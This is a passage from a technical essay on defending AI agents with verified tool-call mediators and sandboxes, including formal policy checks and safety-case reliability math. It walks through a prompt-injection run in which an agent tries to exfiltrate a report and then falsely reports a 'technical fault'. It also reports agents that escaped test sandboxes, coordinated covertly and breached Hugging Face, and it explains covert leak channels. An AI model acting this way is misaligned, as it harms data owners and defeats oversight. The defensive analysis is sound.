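Vatsa and colleagues first tried AutoCedar on 221 tasks. With each of two models, it produced a passing policy for every task, in fewer than three attempts on average. These tasks came with a schema and a target, so they tested only the third stage. Feedback improved the results on 100 of the tasks. A model that received the target but had only one attempt passed 84, one that received the verifier's unprocessed output passed 94, and one that received AutoCedar's instructions passed all 100.

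A second experiment tested whether the target itself was right. It used 200 requirements, each with a reference policy that the systems could not read. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89.0%). When the same model wrote policies directly, they matched the reference in 132 cases (66.0%). Both methods received the correct schema, which removes one source of error.

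AutoCedar did not finish three of the 22 cases it missed. In the other 19, the solver certified that the policy satisfied its target, but the target was wrong. In 17 of those, a floor required the policy to allow something that the reference denies, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Real documents may produce more of these errors, because the test requirements, which a language model wrote from structured specifications, were unusually explicit. The experiments also do not show how well human reviewers would do.

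AutoCedar creates floors and ceilings only for actions that the requirements mention. If the report requirements never mention deleting files and the model adds a rule that permits it, no check of the target will fail. The owner could close this gap with one more query that checks whether the policy allows any action outside the reviewed list.

### Solver checks on sandbox rules

Sandbox settings, like tool rules, can interact badly. The documentation of *Policy Prover*, a small project, gives two examples. A writable mount can override a read-only file system, and a wildcard port range can make a list of allowed connections far too broad. The tool translates the active sandbox policy into constraints for Z3, which checks whether any concrete values would produce a dangerous result.

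OpenShell has a component with the same name. According to NVIDIA, an operator defines boundaries, and the prover checks whether the permissions in its model, including access that service providers contribute, stay within them. It either proves that they do or identifies a specific action that would cross a boundary. A reviewer can use this result when deciding on a proposed change.

For the report task, the most useful boundary would be one that stops every process in the sandbox from reaching anything except the broker, since the mediator's proof depends on it. But a solver can prove this only for a model of the sandbox. The proof would not cover a kernel bug or, if the model contains only names, a second website behind a permitted address.

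### Why revising a policy is risky

Owners change policies often, and a change to either layer can invalidate an argument about the other. OpenShell can let an agent request new network access after a refusal, although this feature is off by default. The agent receives details of the blocked request and drafts a rule, which a developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects. NVIDIA tells developers to judge the rule and treat the agent's explanation only as supporting context.

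Suppose the report agent proposes a rule that lets Python fetch one page from the exchange-rate service. The rule is narrow and the agent's reason for it is honest. But if the developer approves it, the script has a connection that bypasses the owner's separate mediator, so complete mediation no longer holds. The developer would notice this only if they knew about the mediator's proof.

OpenShell can reload network rules while the agent runs, but NVIDIA explains that changes to file and process rules require a new sandbox. An owner who tightens network rules along with file or process rules therefore needs to recreate the sandbox, because a reload would apply only the network changes.

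#### A wider permission that blocks a workflow

Tool rules with quotas have a less obvious problem. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task in which an agent may delete objects A and B once each. The policy lists a permission to delete B once, followed by a permission to delete A once. For each call, Agenra uses the first matching permission that still has quota. Suppose the owner then widens the first permission to cover either object.

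| Agent's calls | Original policy | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | Both succeed | A uses the first permission, so B has none left and fails |
| Delete B, then A | Both succeed | Both succeed |
| Delete A, then A again | The second deletion fails | Both succeed |

The change blocks a legitimate workflow and allows a forbidden one. Comparing the policies one request at a time would not reveal the lost workflow, because the new policy allows each individual deletion that the old one did. A test that deleted B first would also miss it. Plain Cedar cannot lose a workflow this way because it keeps no quotas. If the new policy allows every request that the old one allowed, every old sequence of requests still works.

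A more flexible way of assigning permissions would fix this workflow, but not every workflow. Suppose one permission allows deleting A or B, another allows deleting A or C, and each works once. When the agent deletes A, the monitor has to use up one of them without any information about which the agent will need later. A later deletion of B fails if the monitor used the first, and a later deletion of C fails if it used the second.

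#### Proving that old workflows survive

Agenra therefore checks revisions before the owner installs them. A revision from policy *P* to *P′* preserves workflows if *P′* admits every sequence of calls that *P* admits, given the same results from the tools. There are infinitely many possible arguments and results, so the check can't try them all.

The proof that a new policy still allows every old workflow uses a relation between the quota counts under the two policies. The relation must include the pair of starting counts. Whenever the old policy can admit a call from one pair of related counts, the new policy must admit it too, and the resulting counts must again be related. The result then follows by induction for workflows of any length. Such a relation always exists for some changes, including raising a quota, adding a permission at the end, and swapping two permissions that never match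 the same call. For other changes, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks it, so nobody has to trust the proposal.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions to test this, including all 24 orderings of a policy with four permissions. A separate program found that 21 preserved every workflow and 30 did not. The checks certified all 21 and none of the 30, and the team confirmed each lost workflow by replaying it. Because the team chose the revisions, the perfect score may not carry over to other policies. In general, a revision that fails the checks may still be harmless. The proof assumes that the monitor handles one call at a time.

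They also tried Agenra on a real change. The developers of Dyad, an open-source app builder, had raised an agent's free quota from five messages to ten, and Agenra certified the change. But when the team ran Dyad's own quota functions, they found that Dyad refunds failed messages and resets its count after a period, and their model does neither. The certificate therefore applies only to successful messages within one period.

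#### Preserving workflows and preserving safety

A revision can preserve every old workflow and still be unsafe. If the report's owner raises the directory-lookup quota from one to two, the agent can confirm Alice's address before sending. Raising the email quota to two also preserves the old workflows, and Agenra certifies the change, but the agent can now send Alice a second email.

To catch the second case, the owner has to describe the forbidden outcome separately, along with a useful outcome. Agenra can then search for both outcomes in all sequences of calls up to a chosen length, given a finite model of what the tools may return. If it finds neither, it labels the policy vacuous, meaning that the policy is safe only because it prevents the task.

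The result depends on how well those descriptions cover what the owner cares about. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues made 67 systematic alterations to policies and ran the analysis on each. Seven altered policies did not parse. The analysis found forbidden effects in five, a loss of usefulness in 22, and both in two. For the remaining 31, it gave the same verdicts as before the change, so an unchanged verdict does not prove that a revision changed nothing.

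## Which failures each layer stops and which pass through both

The two layers stop different failures even when the tool rules and the sandbox rules agree. A layer prevents a failure if it stops the harmful effect from happening, and limits the damage if the effect happens but reaches fewer people, files or machines. This difference matters a lot for an email, which nobody can recall, and little for a deleted copy of a file.

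The table applies to the closed version of the report task, in which the Python script has no network device and can reach the outside only through the broker and its mediator.

| Failure | Mediator | Isolation layer | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the wrong person through the permitted tool | Prevents | No effect | The policy has the right address, and only the broker can send mail |
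| Second copy of an email | Prevents | No effect | The mediator records each attempt before the send and keeps the record |
| Undeclared connection from Python | Limits, by keeping data out of the sandbox | Prevents | The sandbox has no other exit |
| Deletion of files outside the workspace | Prevents, if a tool outside the sandbox would delete them | Prevents, if a script would | The sandbox contains only the workspace |
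| Exhausted memory or processor time | Limits, by capping calls | Protects the host; the script may still crash | Every run has a memory limit and a time limit |
| Bug in the mediator's parser | Fails | Limits, if the parser has its own sandbox | The broker acts only on the value that the mediator checked |
| Kernel bug | Limits, if it runs on another machine | Fails; a microVM limits the damage | The attacker has no second bug |
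| Policy that omits a rule | Allows the action | Limits, if the action needs something the sandbox withholds | The tool does its work inside the sandbox |
| Harm in the text of an answer | No effect | No effect | None would help |
| Leak through timing | Limits, if the broker fixes the time of sending | Limits, by separating programs on the processor | The owner knows what hardware the programs share |
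| Leak through permitted content | Limits, by fixing the format and number of messages | No effect | The agent has few choices about the content |

### Failures in permitted tools

If a planted instruction leads the agent to address the public summary to a stranger, the mediator checks the address against the one in the directory and refuses the request. The isolation layer can't help, because the request uses the one channel the owner left open. But the recipient rule covers only mail that goes through `send_email`. In November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. Such scripts may never make a tool call, so a recipient rule might not apply to them. In the report task they would still fail, because the sandbox contains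 neither the mail password nor any outgoing mail.

The mediator also stops a second copy of the email because it reserves the quota for the first attempt before dispatch. Two faults outside its decision procedure could still let a duplicate through. If the mediator keeps its record only in memory and then restarts, the quota resets to one. If the broker's mail library retries automatically after a timeout, it can send a second message without a second tool call.

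### Failures beneath the tool-call interface

When the column-adding script tries to upload the report, the mediator has already admitted the run, but the upload fails because the sandbox has no network device. The mediator can still limit the damage if someone forgot to close another way out of the sandbox. If the owner gives the script only the column it has to add up, a leak exposes those numbers rather than the whole report.

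Overlooked ways out of a sandbox are often tools that run outside it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that a sandbox protects completely only if it mediates all relevant effects. The paper gives the example of IronClaw, an agent whose WebAssembly sandbox covers the tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through a Model Context Protocol server. NemoClaw, another agent system, avoids most of this problem by putting the whole agent in a sandbox.

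Which layer protects the owner's files also depends on where a tool runs. Suppose the agent's clean-up script contains a wrong path and deletes everything beneath it. According to a University of Cambridge guide, a script in one of Docker's sandboxes for coding agents can access the current project but not the rest of the host's file system. The script could therefore delete the project but not the owner's other files. Local tool servers, however, run on the host, and Docker advises users to treat them as trusted. If one of these servers offers a delete function, only a mediator can stop the agent from misusing it.

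A script can also do harm without reaching anything, for example by adding to a list until the memory is full. A control group's memory limit or a microVM's fixed memory makes the script fail while the host keeps running. The mediator could limit the agent to twenty runs, but a single admitted run can loop forever, so each run also needs a time limit. Memory and processor limits do not control spending on calls to the language model. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the security company CrowdStrike, describes how the company caps its own agents' tool calls, request rates, parallel activity, running time and spending. An agent can exceed a cap only if a person agrees. CrowdStrike acknowledges that caps limit volume but do not separate legitimate busy runs from malicious ones.

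The script may instead flood the broker with requests until the mediator stops responding. If the broker refuses every request it cannot check, the flood delays Alice's email but doesn't leak anything.

### Faults in the layers themselves

A bug in the mediator's parser is dangerous because Moon and Varshney assume the parser is correct, and their proof covers only what happens after parsing. Suppose the agent's recipient field contains Alice's address, a line break and a stranger's address. The parser stops at the line break, so the mediator approves a message to Alice, but a mail library that reads the original text sends the message to both addresses.

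This bug is nearly harmless if the broker itself builds the message from the value the mediator checked. A parsing mistake can then only turn one request into another, and the mediator still allows or blocks the resulting request.

Memory errors are worse, since an attacker might use them to run code inside the mediator. Isolation helps if the owner also isolates parts of the mediator. The parser can run as a separate process, without the mail password or network access, and pass typed values to the verified code. An attacker who controls the parser can submit any value of the type, but the proof covers every such value. The facts about the report and the directory must come from another source, because a compromised parser could forge them.

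A kernel bug can break the isolation layer. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let ordinary programs gain higher privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. A script that exploited such a flaw could take over the host if it ran in a container, but only the guest if it ran in a microVM. If the mediator and broker run on another machine, the attacker still has to go through them to send mail, but they cannot protect the report once the attacker controls a host with an internet connection. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that every successful escape in its container benchmark used a vulnerability that was already public, so installing updates promptly would have removed those vulnerabilities.

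An omitted rule is a specification gap. If the report policy has no rule about the email's body, the sandbox cannot keep the raw report from Alice, because the broker sends the email. A sandbox could help if the owner instead forgot to restrict a tool that deletes files. If that tool runs in a sandbox with one copy of the report, the agent can delete only the copy. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on deployed models, describes sandboxing as a bound that holds even after the policy layer has authorised an action.

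### What neither layer prevents

A false reply from the agent can pass through both layers. After sending the summary, the agent may tell the owner that the email failed, and the owner then sends Alice another copy by hand. The agent made no forbidden tool call, and no process escaped its sandbox. Attacks through the reply remained common when Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into verified checks on tool calls, but it doesn't cover rules about what an agent may say.

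Leaks through timing are harder to notice. Suppose a hostile agent has read a private field and can choose when to send its one permitted email. The minute of the hour can take 60 values, so it carries log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits to anyone who knows the code and can see when the message arrives. The owner can close this channel by having the broker send the email at a time fixed in advance. Using separate cores or machines reduces the timing channels inside the processor.

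Permitted content can carry more. If Sanitize lets the agent choose the order of ten public rows, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, or about 21.8 bits, enough to encode any whole-number salary below 3.6 million even though every word of the email is public. Fixing the row order removes this channel. If the owner leaves both the order and the minute open, the quota of one email still limits the leak through them to about 28 bits. *LACUNA* (2026), which proposes checking an agent's code before it runs, makes a related criticism of policy languages such as Cedar: they can restrict access to a list of resources but cannot constrain how information flows inside a permitted operation.

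This calculation assumes that the agent leaks data deliberately and that an accomplice can decode the message. An agent that only makes mistakes is more likely to leak data by typing a private phone number into a public comment field, and Sanitize would pass the number on.

### One run with three harmful steps

The owner asks the agent to email Alice the public summary and to report the column total. An attacker has planted a claim in the report that a compliance archive must receive a full copy. The attacker controls the address given for the archive.

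1. The agent asks for the report. The mediator admits the read, and a program outside the sandbox puts a copy in `/work`.
2. The agent looks up Alice, and the directory's answer fills the recipient slot.
3. Following the planted sentence, the agent calls `send_email` with the raw report and the archive's address. The mediator refuses and records the attempt. The refusal does not use up the quota.
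4. The agent writes a script that adds up the column and then uploads the report to the archive's server. The mediator admits the run without analysing the code. The script computes the total, but its connection fails because the sandbox has no network device.
5. The agent calls Sanitize on the original report and gets a Public summary.
6. The agent sends this summary to Alice. All the rules hold, so the mediator reserves the one permitted attempt and the broker sends the message.
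7. The agent gives the owner the correct total. It adds that a technical fault prevented delivery to the compliance archive and asks the owner to forward the report there.

The last step passes both layers. The label rules allow the answer because the owner may read everything in the report, and the sandbox permits displaying text. If the owner believes the request and forwards the report from an ordinary mail program, the attacker receives it through a channel that neither layer controls.

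The owner's one good chance to notice is the mediator's record of step 3. It contains the same address as the agent's request, so a screen that showed refused calls beside the answer would reveal that the "technical fault" was a refusal. Step 4 leaves weaker evidence because, without a network device, there are no packets to record. The owner would learn of the attempted upload only from the script's code or error messages.

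### Measures for the remaining rows

Several other measures deal with what the two layers let through:

- **Human approval.** *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a mandatory human check on the riskiest actions, whose consequences can extend beyond the sandbox.
- **Preview.** A tool that shows the finished email before sending it, one of the controls that *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends for sensitive tools, gives a person a chance to notice a missing rule.
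- **Monitoring.** Somebody, or another program, has to review the whole course of a run, as OpenAI began to do after it paused internal access to a model built for long tasks (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the change).
- **Recovery.** The owner needs snapshots of the workspace, partly because a sandbox that stops a script halfway can leave files in an inconsistent state.
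- **Checks on the answer.** The owner should compare important claims with their source and confirm any request to act through a separate contact.

Approval can fail because the text that deceives the agent can also deceive the person reviewing its action, as with the forwarded report. CrowdStrike therefore shows the reviewer the command and its context, and treats a missing reply as a refusal.

### A business agent that only calls remote tools

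When a customer-service agent looks up orders, issues refunds and changes bookings without running its own code, the mediator provides most of the protection. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes benchmark tools that execute any well-formed call, including one that cancels a non-refundable reservation. The tool returns no error, so the system has no signal that the agent has broken the policy. A sandbox around the agent would not help, because the cancellation happens in the airline's database.

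Without an interpreter, the rows about Python connections and local files mostly no longer apply. A mediator may then be enough on its own if every tool is remote and has a predictable effect, the mediator runs in a separate process, and only that process holds the credentials. An ordinary container around the agent framework is still sensible, since the framework reads untrusted text and may contain bugs.

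The remaining failures are mostly omitted rules and harmful answers. A company can require approval for large refunds, but no approval screen will catch an agent that tells a customer the wrong return deadline. This assessment changes if the agent has even one tool that runs code, because it can then cause effects that no tool-call rule describes.

### A coding agent with a shell

A coding agent needs to install packages, edit many files and run programs it has just written. No mediator can predict what all of these actions will do, so isolation has to provide most of the protection. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Codex-style agents run each task in its own cloud sandbox with a snapshot of the files, network restrictions and resource limits. Restoring the snapshot can also undo a bad deletion inside the project.

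Isolation may be enough if the sandbox holds no credentials for outside services, can connect only to the language model, and returns changes that a developer reviews before running them. It is not enough when the agent is allowed to publish a package or upload code to a shared repository, because these actions use permitted services and can affect people who never chose to run the agent's work.

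CrowdStrike intercepts such commands before they execute and refuses some of them, including those that upload code or publish packages. It concedes that a new kind of command could evade its pattern matching, and relies on network restrictions to stop what gets through. If an agent has to publish packages, its owner can give it a narrow `publish` tool instead. The mediator then checks the package name, version and approval, and the shell still has no credentials.

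### A laboratory test of a model with strong cyber skills

Laboratories sometimes test how dangerous a model could be by asking it to break into a practice system. The tool rules must permit attack commands during these tests, so containment depends mostly on the sandbox, which must contain a model chosen for its ability to defeat such barriers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this failed in July 2026. OpenAI had disabled internet access for the tests but let the sandboxes use an internal service for installing software packages. Agents used the service as a message board to share discoveries between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet, then compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the table's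 assumption that it had no other exit was false because the permitted service had network access of its own.

A broker that accepted only the name of a package from a short list would probably have left the agents much less room to send messages or attack the service. The laboratory could verify a broker that small. So a mediator is useful even in this setting, though its task is to narrow a channel rather than judge whether an exploit is acceptable.

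In other failures, the model did not need to escape. Raftari's *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) compares the OpenAI case with tests of Anthropic and Google models in which supposedly closed environments had internet access by mistake. Google's Gemini entered systems at three real organisations, guessing a password in one case and using publicly exposed credentials in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time, but it had already gained access. Little information about these tests is public, and Raftari treats the detailed causes as provisional.

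Being able to reach a system over the network does not mean an agent has permission to attack it. One fictional target shared its name with a real company. The laboratory therefore has to confirm before and during each run that the environment is closed. If a test needs an outside connection, a program outside the sandbox must check the exact target. METR, which evaluates advanced models, documents a system called Hawk that refuses wildcards in its list of permitted hosts, keeps credentials for the model out of the agent's environment, and can cut a scoring service off from the network so the agent cannot reach it.

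AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* likewise places the program that runs the test outside the sandbox and sends commands in. AISI offers virtual machines for high-risk tests and classifies isolation by the tools a model may use, its access to the host and its access to the network. It also warns that a future agent might attack the testing program from inside the sandbox. As in the parser row, whatever reads the sandbox's output therefore has to treat it as hostile.

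Isolation may be enough without a policy on individual commands if the test is entirely offline and the environment contains nothing worth stealing. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), a study of agents built for offensive security, argues that such a policy adds little when the agent's working environment is temporary and has no access to sensitive material. The systems it examined mostly relied on checking the arguments of tool calls.

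Even then, a model that can find unknown flaws needs monitoring and a person with authority to stop the run. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates in retrospect that the monitor it has since deployed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. However, its staff had already seen some of the agents' messages and internet access in late May without recognising what they meant.

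The tests also gave agents little reason to stop. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A laboratory can give agents less reason to try to get around its sandbox by removing broken tasks and rewarding agents that report being stuck.

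## How a layered deployment is justified

The usual argument for putting several controls around an agent is that an attacker has to defeat all of them. If each control rarely fails, they should almost never all fail at once. This argument holds for some failures in the report task but not for others, so the owner has to work out where it applies before relying on it.

### Two practitioners' versions

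*Every layer counts* (Red Hat, 2026) describes six layers for agents on Red Hat's software platform. The design rule is to build each layer on the assumption that an attacker has breached the one above it. A hardened platform is at the bottom. Above it are a small virtual machine around each workload, a sandbox around each process, checks on conversations and tool calls, automated attacks on the agent, and a system that gives each agent an identity and traces its calls.

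The rule works in one direction only. The virtual machine has to hold after the process sandbox fails, but the process sandbox does not have to hold once an attacker controls the machine beneath it. The report agent's layers have the same relationship, because the mediator depends on the sandbox and not the reverse.

CrowdStrike makes the stronger claim that its seven layers are independent and that the others will catch a failure or misconfiguration in any one. The layers are an isolated network, a virtual machine, containers, per-process limits, checks on tool calls, checks on shell commands and resource caps. Its main security argument, which it calls the compound effect, is that an action has to pass the check for its channel and then get through four containment layers.

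CrowdStrike's description shows that the layers share some parts. One supervisor process limits the agent's process, filters its network traffic, adds credentials to requests and keeps the audit log, so a bug in the supervisor could affect all four. The checks on tool calls and on shell commands do not back each other up, and some layers may be inactive in a given experiment. CrowdStrike reports that none of its offensive agents has escaped, but it does not give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

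Neither company multiplies the layers' failure probabilities, although calling layers "independent" suggests that one could. If seven layers each failed on one attempt in ten, and their failures were independent, all seven would fail once in ten million attempts. Software engineers once hoped for similar gains from writing several versions of the same program.

### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several people separately write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers accepted each version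 only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and eight programs failed at once on two of those.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. This fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed on every input where the second did. The students were told not to discuss the project, and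 the common faults that the researchers examined first all involved programs from both universities. The programmers probably shared faults because some parts of a problem are difficult for everyone.

Knight and Leveson's result means that a system with several versions may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts. They tested only one application, and they did not conclude that extra versions are useless.

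The question matters again because language models can write extra versions cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. The report's owner could have three models each write a mediator, then take a majority vote of the mediators' decisions. But models trained on similar code may make similar mistakes, and all three would work from the same specification. Red Hat recommends a related kind of diversity, in which one model reviews a tool's definition and a different model uses the tool. An attacker then has to deceive both models, which is probably harder, but their errors may not be independent.

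### An ordinary channel and a possibly perfect one

A mediator and a sandbox have less in common than 27 versions of one program, and the mediator may be simple enough to prove correct. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that multiplying probabilities can be valid for a pair like this.

Their work began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to credibly claim that it has no faults. It was therefore required to fail on at most one in 1,000 of the occasions when the reactor must shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

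Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. The analysis uses two probabilities:

- *p*_A is the probability that A fails on a randomly selected demand.
- *p*_B is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail.

B either contains a fault or does not, and this does not change from one demand to the next, so *p*_B, unlike *p*_A, is not a failure rate.

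| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | System is safe | System is safe |
| A fails | System is safe | System may fail |

Only the last cell allows a system failure. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*_A × *p*_B.

The last step is valid because a failure of A on one demand provides no information about whether B has any fault. With two ordinary channels, a failure of A suggests the demand is difficult, which makes a failure of B on the same demand more likely. Assessors would then need to estimate how closely the channels' difficulties match, which is very hard.

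In an agent deployment, isolation is the natural choice for channel A because nobody can claim that a Linux kernel has no faults. The verified mediator is the candidate for channel B.

#### The conditions on the two numbers

A mediator with a valid proof can still be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as the absence of critical failures, regardless of the specification, so a mediator that correctly enforces an incomplete policy is imperfect. They consider values of *p*_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for highly assured software, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. For a new agent policy, even 1 in 100 may be optimistic. In the AutoCedar experiments, 19 of 200 policies passed the solver's check against an incorrect target.

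Testing can support an estimate of *p*_A as low as about 1 in 10,000, if the test cases are drawn with the same probabilities as demands in real use and the testers can reliably tell whether each result was correct.

The owner will not know either number exactly, and the two may be high or low together. Suppose the owner thinks the team that set up both layers is equally likely to be careful, making both numbers 1%, or careless, making both 9%. Each number averages 5%, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25%, but the correct figure is the average of the products, (0.01% + 0.81%) / 2 = 0.41%.

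Littlewood and Rushby deal with connected doubts by adding a term for a common cause, which is one fault that defeats both layers. If *C* is the probability of such a fault, and *P*_A and *P*_B are the assessor's average estimates when there is none, then

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B.

In the paper's example, *C* is 1 in 100,000, *P*_A is 1 in 1,000 and *P*_B is 1 in 100. The bound is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from *C*, so even two flawless channels would only halve the bound. The paper cites a recommendation in British civil nuclear work that assessors not claim a common-cause probability below 1 in 100,000.

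Another method uses confidence levels, and the paper summarises it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that *p*_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that *p*_B is. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended this work to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

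### Why the result covers agents only in part

Suppose the report agent can delete files by calling a typed delete tool or by writing a Python script. The mediator checks the tool calls but not the script's file operations. Both the tool and the script run in sandboxes that contain only the workspace. The agent tries 100 times to delete files outside the workspace, 90 times with the tool and 10 times with scripts.

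The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Isolation fails on 1% of attempts, and the mediator is imperfect with probability 5%.

| Attempts | Layers that can stop them | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90 with the tool | Mediator and isolation | At most 90 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| 10 with scripts | Isolation only | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 |
| All 100 | | At most 0.145 |

With isolation alone, the expected number of failures would be 1. The mediator reduces it by a factor of almost seven, to 0.145, of which the 10 scripts account for 0.1. Making the mediator perfect would reduce the total only to 0.1, while halving the failure rate of isolation would reduce it to about 0.07, so the owner should now work on the sandbox.

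The average also combines two very different cases. The mediator has a 95% chance of being perfect, in which case the expected number of failures is 0.1. It has a 5% chance of having a fault, and then the expected number could be as high as 1, as if there were no mediator. If the owner sets the common-cause probability *C* even as low as 0.1%, the bound for the 100 attempts rises from 0.145 to about 0.245.

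#### When a broken sandbox bypasses the mediator

For the delete tool, a perfect mediator (B) keeps the system safe even if isolation (A) fails. But when a script uploads the report through an unlisted exit, the upload bypasses the mediator, so complete mediation no longer holds. The cell for "A fails, B is perfect" then describes a leak, and the bound on the leak's probability is *p*_A instead of *p*_A × *p*_B.

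Moon and Varshney classify a verified mediator's guarantee as universal and a sandbox's guarantee as empirical. In a deployment, the mediator's guarantee holds only if the sandbox's does.

The owner's claim that no private data leaves the system depends on both layers working. If the owner has a 1% doubt about the sandbox and a 5% doubt about the mediator, the doubt about the whole claim can be as high as 6%. Multiplying the two doubts would give 0.05%, which is far too low.

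#### An adversary chooses its attempts

Unlike a nuclear reactor, a hostile agent may search for a demand on which the protection will fail. After the mediator refuses its first deletion, the agent can stop using the tool and write scripts instead. If all 100 attempts are scripts, the mediator does not reduce the expected number of failures, which is 1.

The agent also needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real flaws are less random, because an exploit that works once will often work again. A low failure rate in ordinary use therefore provides little evidence about an agent that is looking for flaws. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described gaps in hardened isolation that the company's own red-teaming agents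 had found.

The calculation is more useful for an agent that only makes mistakes, because such an agent does not deliberately target the weakest layer. The owner would still have to estimate how often the agent uses each route.

#### The agent itself as the ordinary channel

An email to the wrong person through the permitted tool is a failure that isolation does not affect. Littlewood and Rushby's analysis of monitored systems fits this case better. In these systems, channel A does the work and a simple monitor watches it for violations. The agent can take the place of A and the mediator the place of the monitor. If *F* is the rate at which the agent attempts something harmful, and *M* is the failure rate due to mechanisms the two share, then

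rate of harmful effects ≤ *M* + *F* × *P*_B.

In LeanGuard's customer-service tests, unguarded agents made forbidden calls in at least 2% of runs. If there is a 5% chance that the mediator is imperfect and there are no shared mechanisms, the bound would be about 0.1% of runs, again assuming that the agent does not look for the mediator's faults. An owner who expects a hostile agent should assume a harmful attempt in every run, which raises the bound to 5%.

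Monitors can also cause harm by intervening when they should not. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, whose pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls in May 1997. The aircraft was rolling so fast that a monitor classified the readings as implausible, registered a data connection fault, and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while. The monitor applied its rule correctly, but the rule was a poor test for a faulty connection.

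For the report agent, a wrong refusal delays one email. It could do more damage if it stopped an agent halfway through moving records between two databases. Each layer that can refuse an action adds another source of wrong refusals, so the owner has to weigh the harm they could do when deciding whether to add a layer.

### Common causes in an agent deployment

The mediator and the isolation layer can differ completely in design and still fail together because of something they share.

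| What the layers share | How one fault defeats both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Host | A kernel bug lets the script leave its sandbox and change the mediator's record | Run the mediator on another machine |
| Policy author | One person's misunderstanding enters both the tool rules and the sandbox rules | Have a second person list the forbidden outcomes independently |
| Configuration | A file fails to load, and both layers start with permissive defaults | Make each layer refuse to start without its own rules |
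| Permitted service | Both layers allow a service that can reach the internet itself | Remove the service, or put a narrow broker in front of it |

The second row shows a drawback of deriving both sets of rules from one declaration. The rules can't disagree, but if the owner forgets to mark salaries as private, both layers will treat them as public. The owner can keep the single declaration and ask somebody who has not read it to write the tests.

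CrowdStrike's process sandbox handles the third row well because it stops if its configuration fails to load, instead of starting with an empty or permissive policy. Even when every file loads, defaults can be a problem. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, automatically gives each workload a token, which Red Hat warns a compromised agent could use to move through the cluster. Red Hat also promotes having all six of its layers in one platform. This probably reduces configuration mistakes between them, but one administrator's account or one faulty update might then affect several layers.

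Aviation provides an example of a less visible common cause. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. A fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. Another device measured the fuel separately and could raise an alarm, but the warning system suppressed the alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby attribute the failures of both the fuel control and the warning to the same mistaken idea of what made a computer healthy. An agent's operator would make a similar mistake by showing alarms from the sandbox only when the mediator reports a fault.

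### A safety case for the report task

No single multiplication covers the whole deployment, so the owner needs an argument for where each layer matters. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

Here the context is one run on one report, with a particular model. The Python script runs in a microVM with no network device, and the mediator and mail broker run on another machine. The owner's claim is that the agent's actions will disclose private fields to nobody except the model's provider, and that Alice will receive at most one email, which contains only the public summary. Five sub-claims support it:

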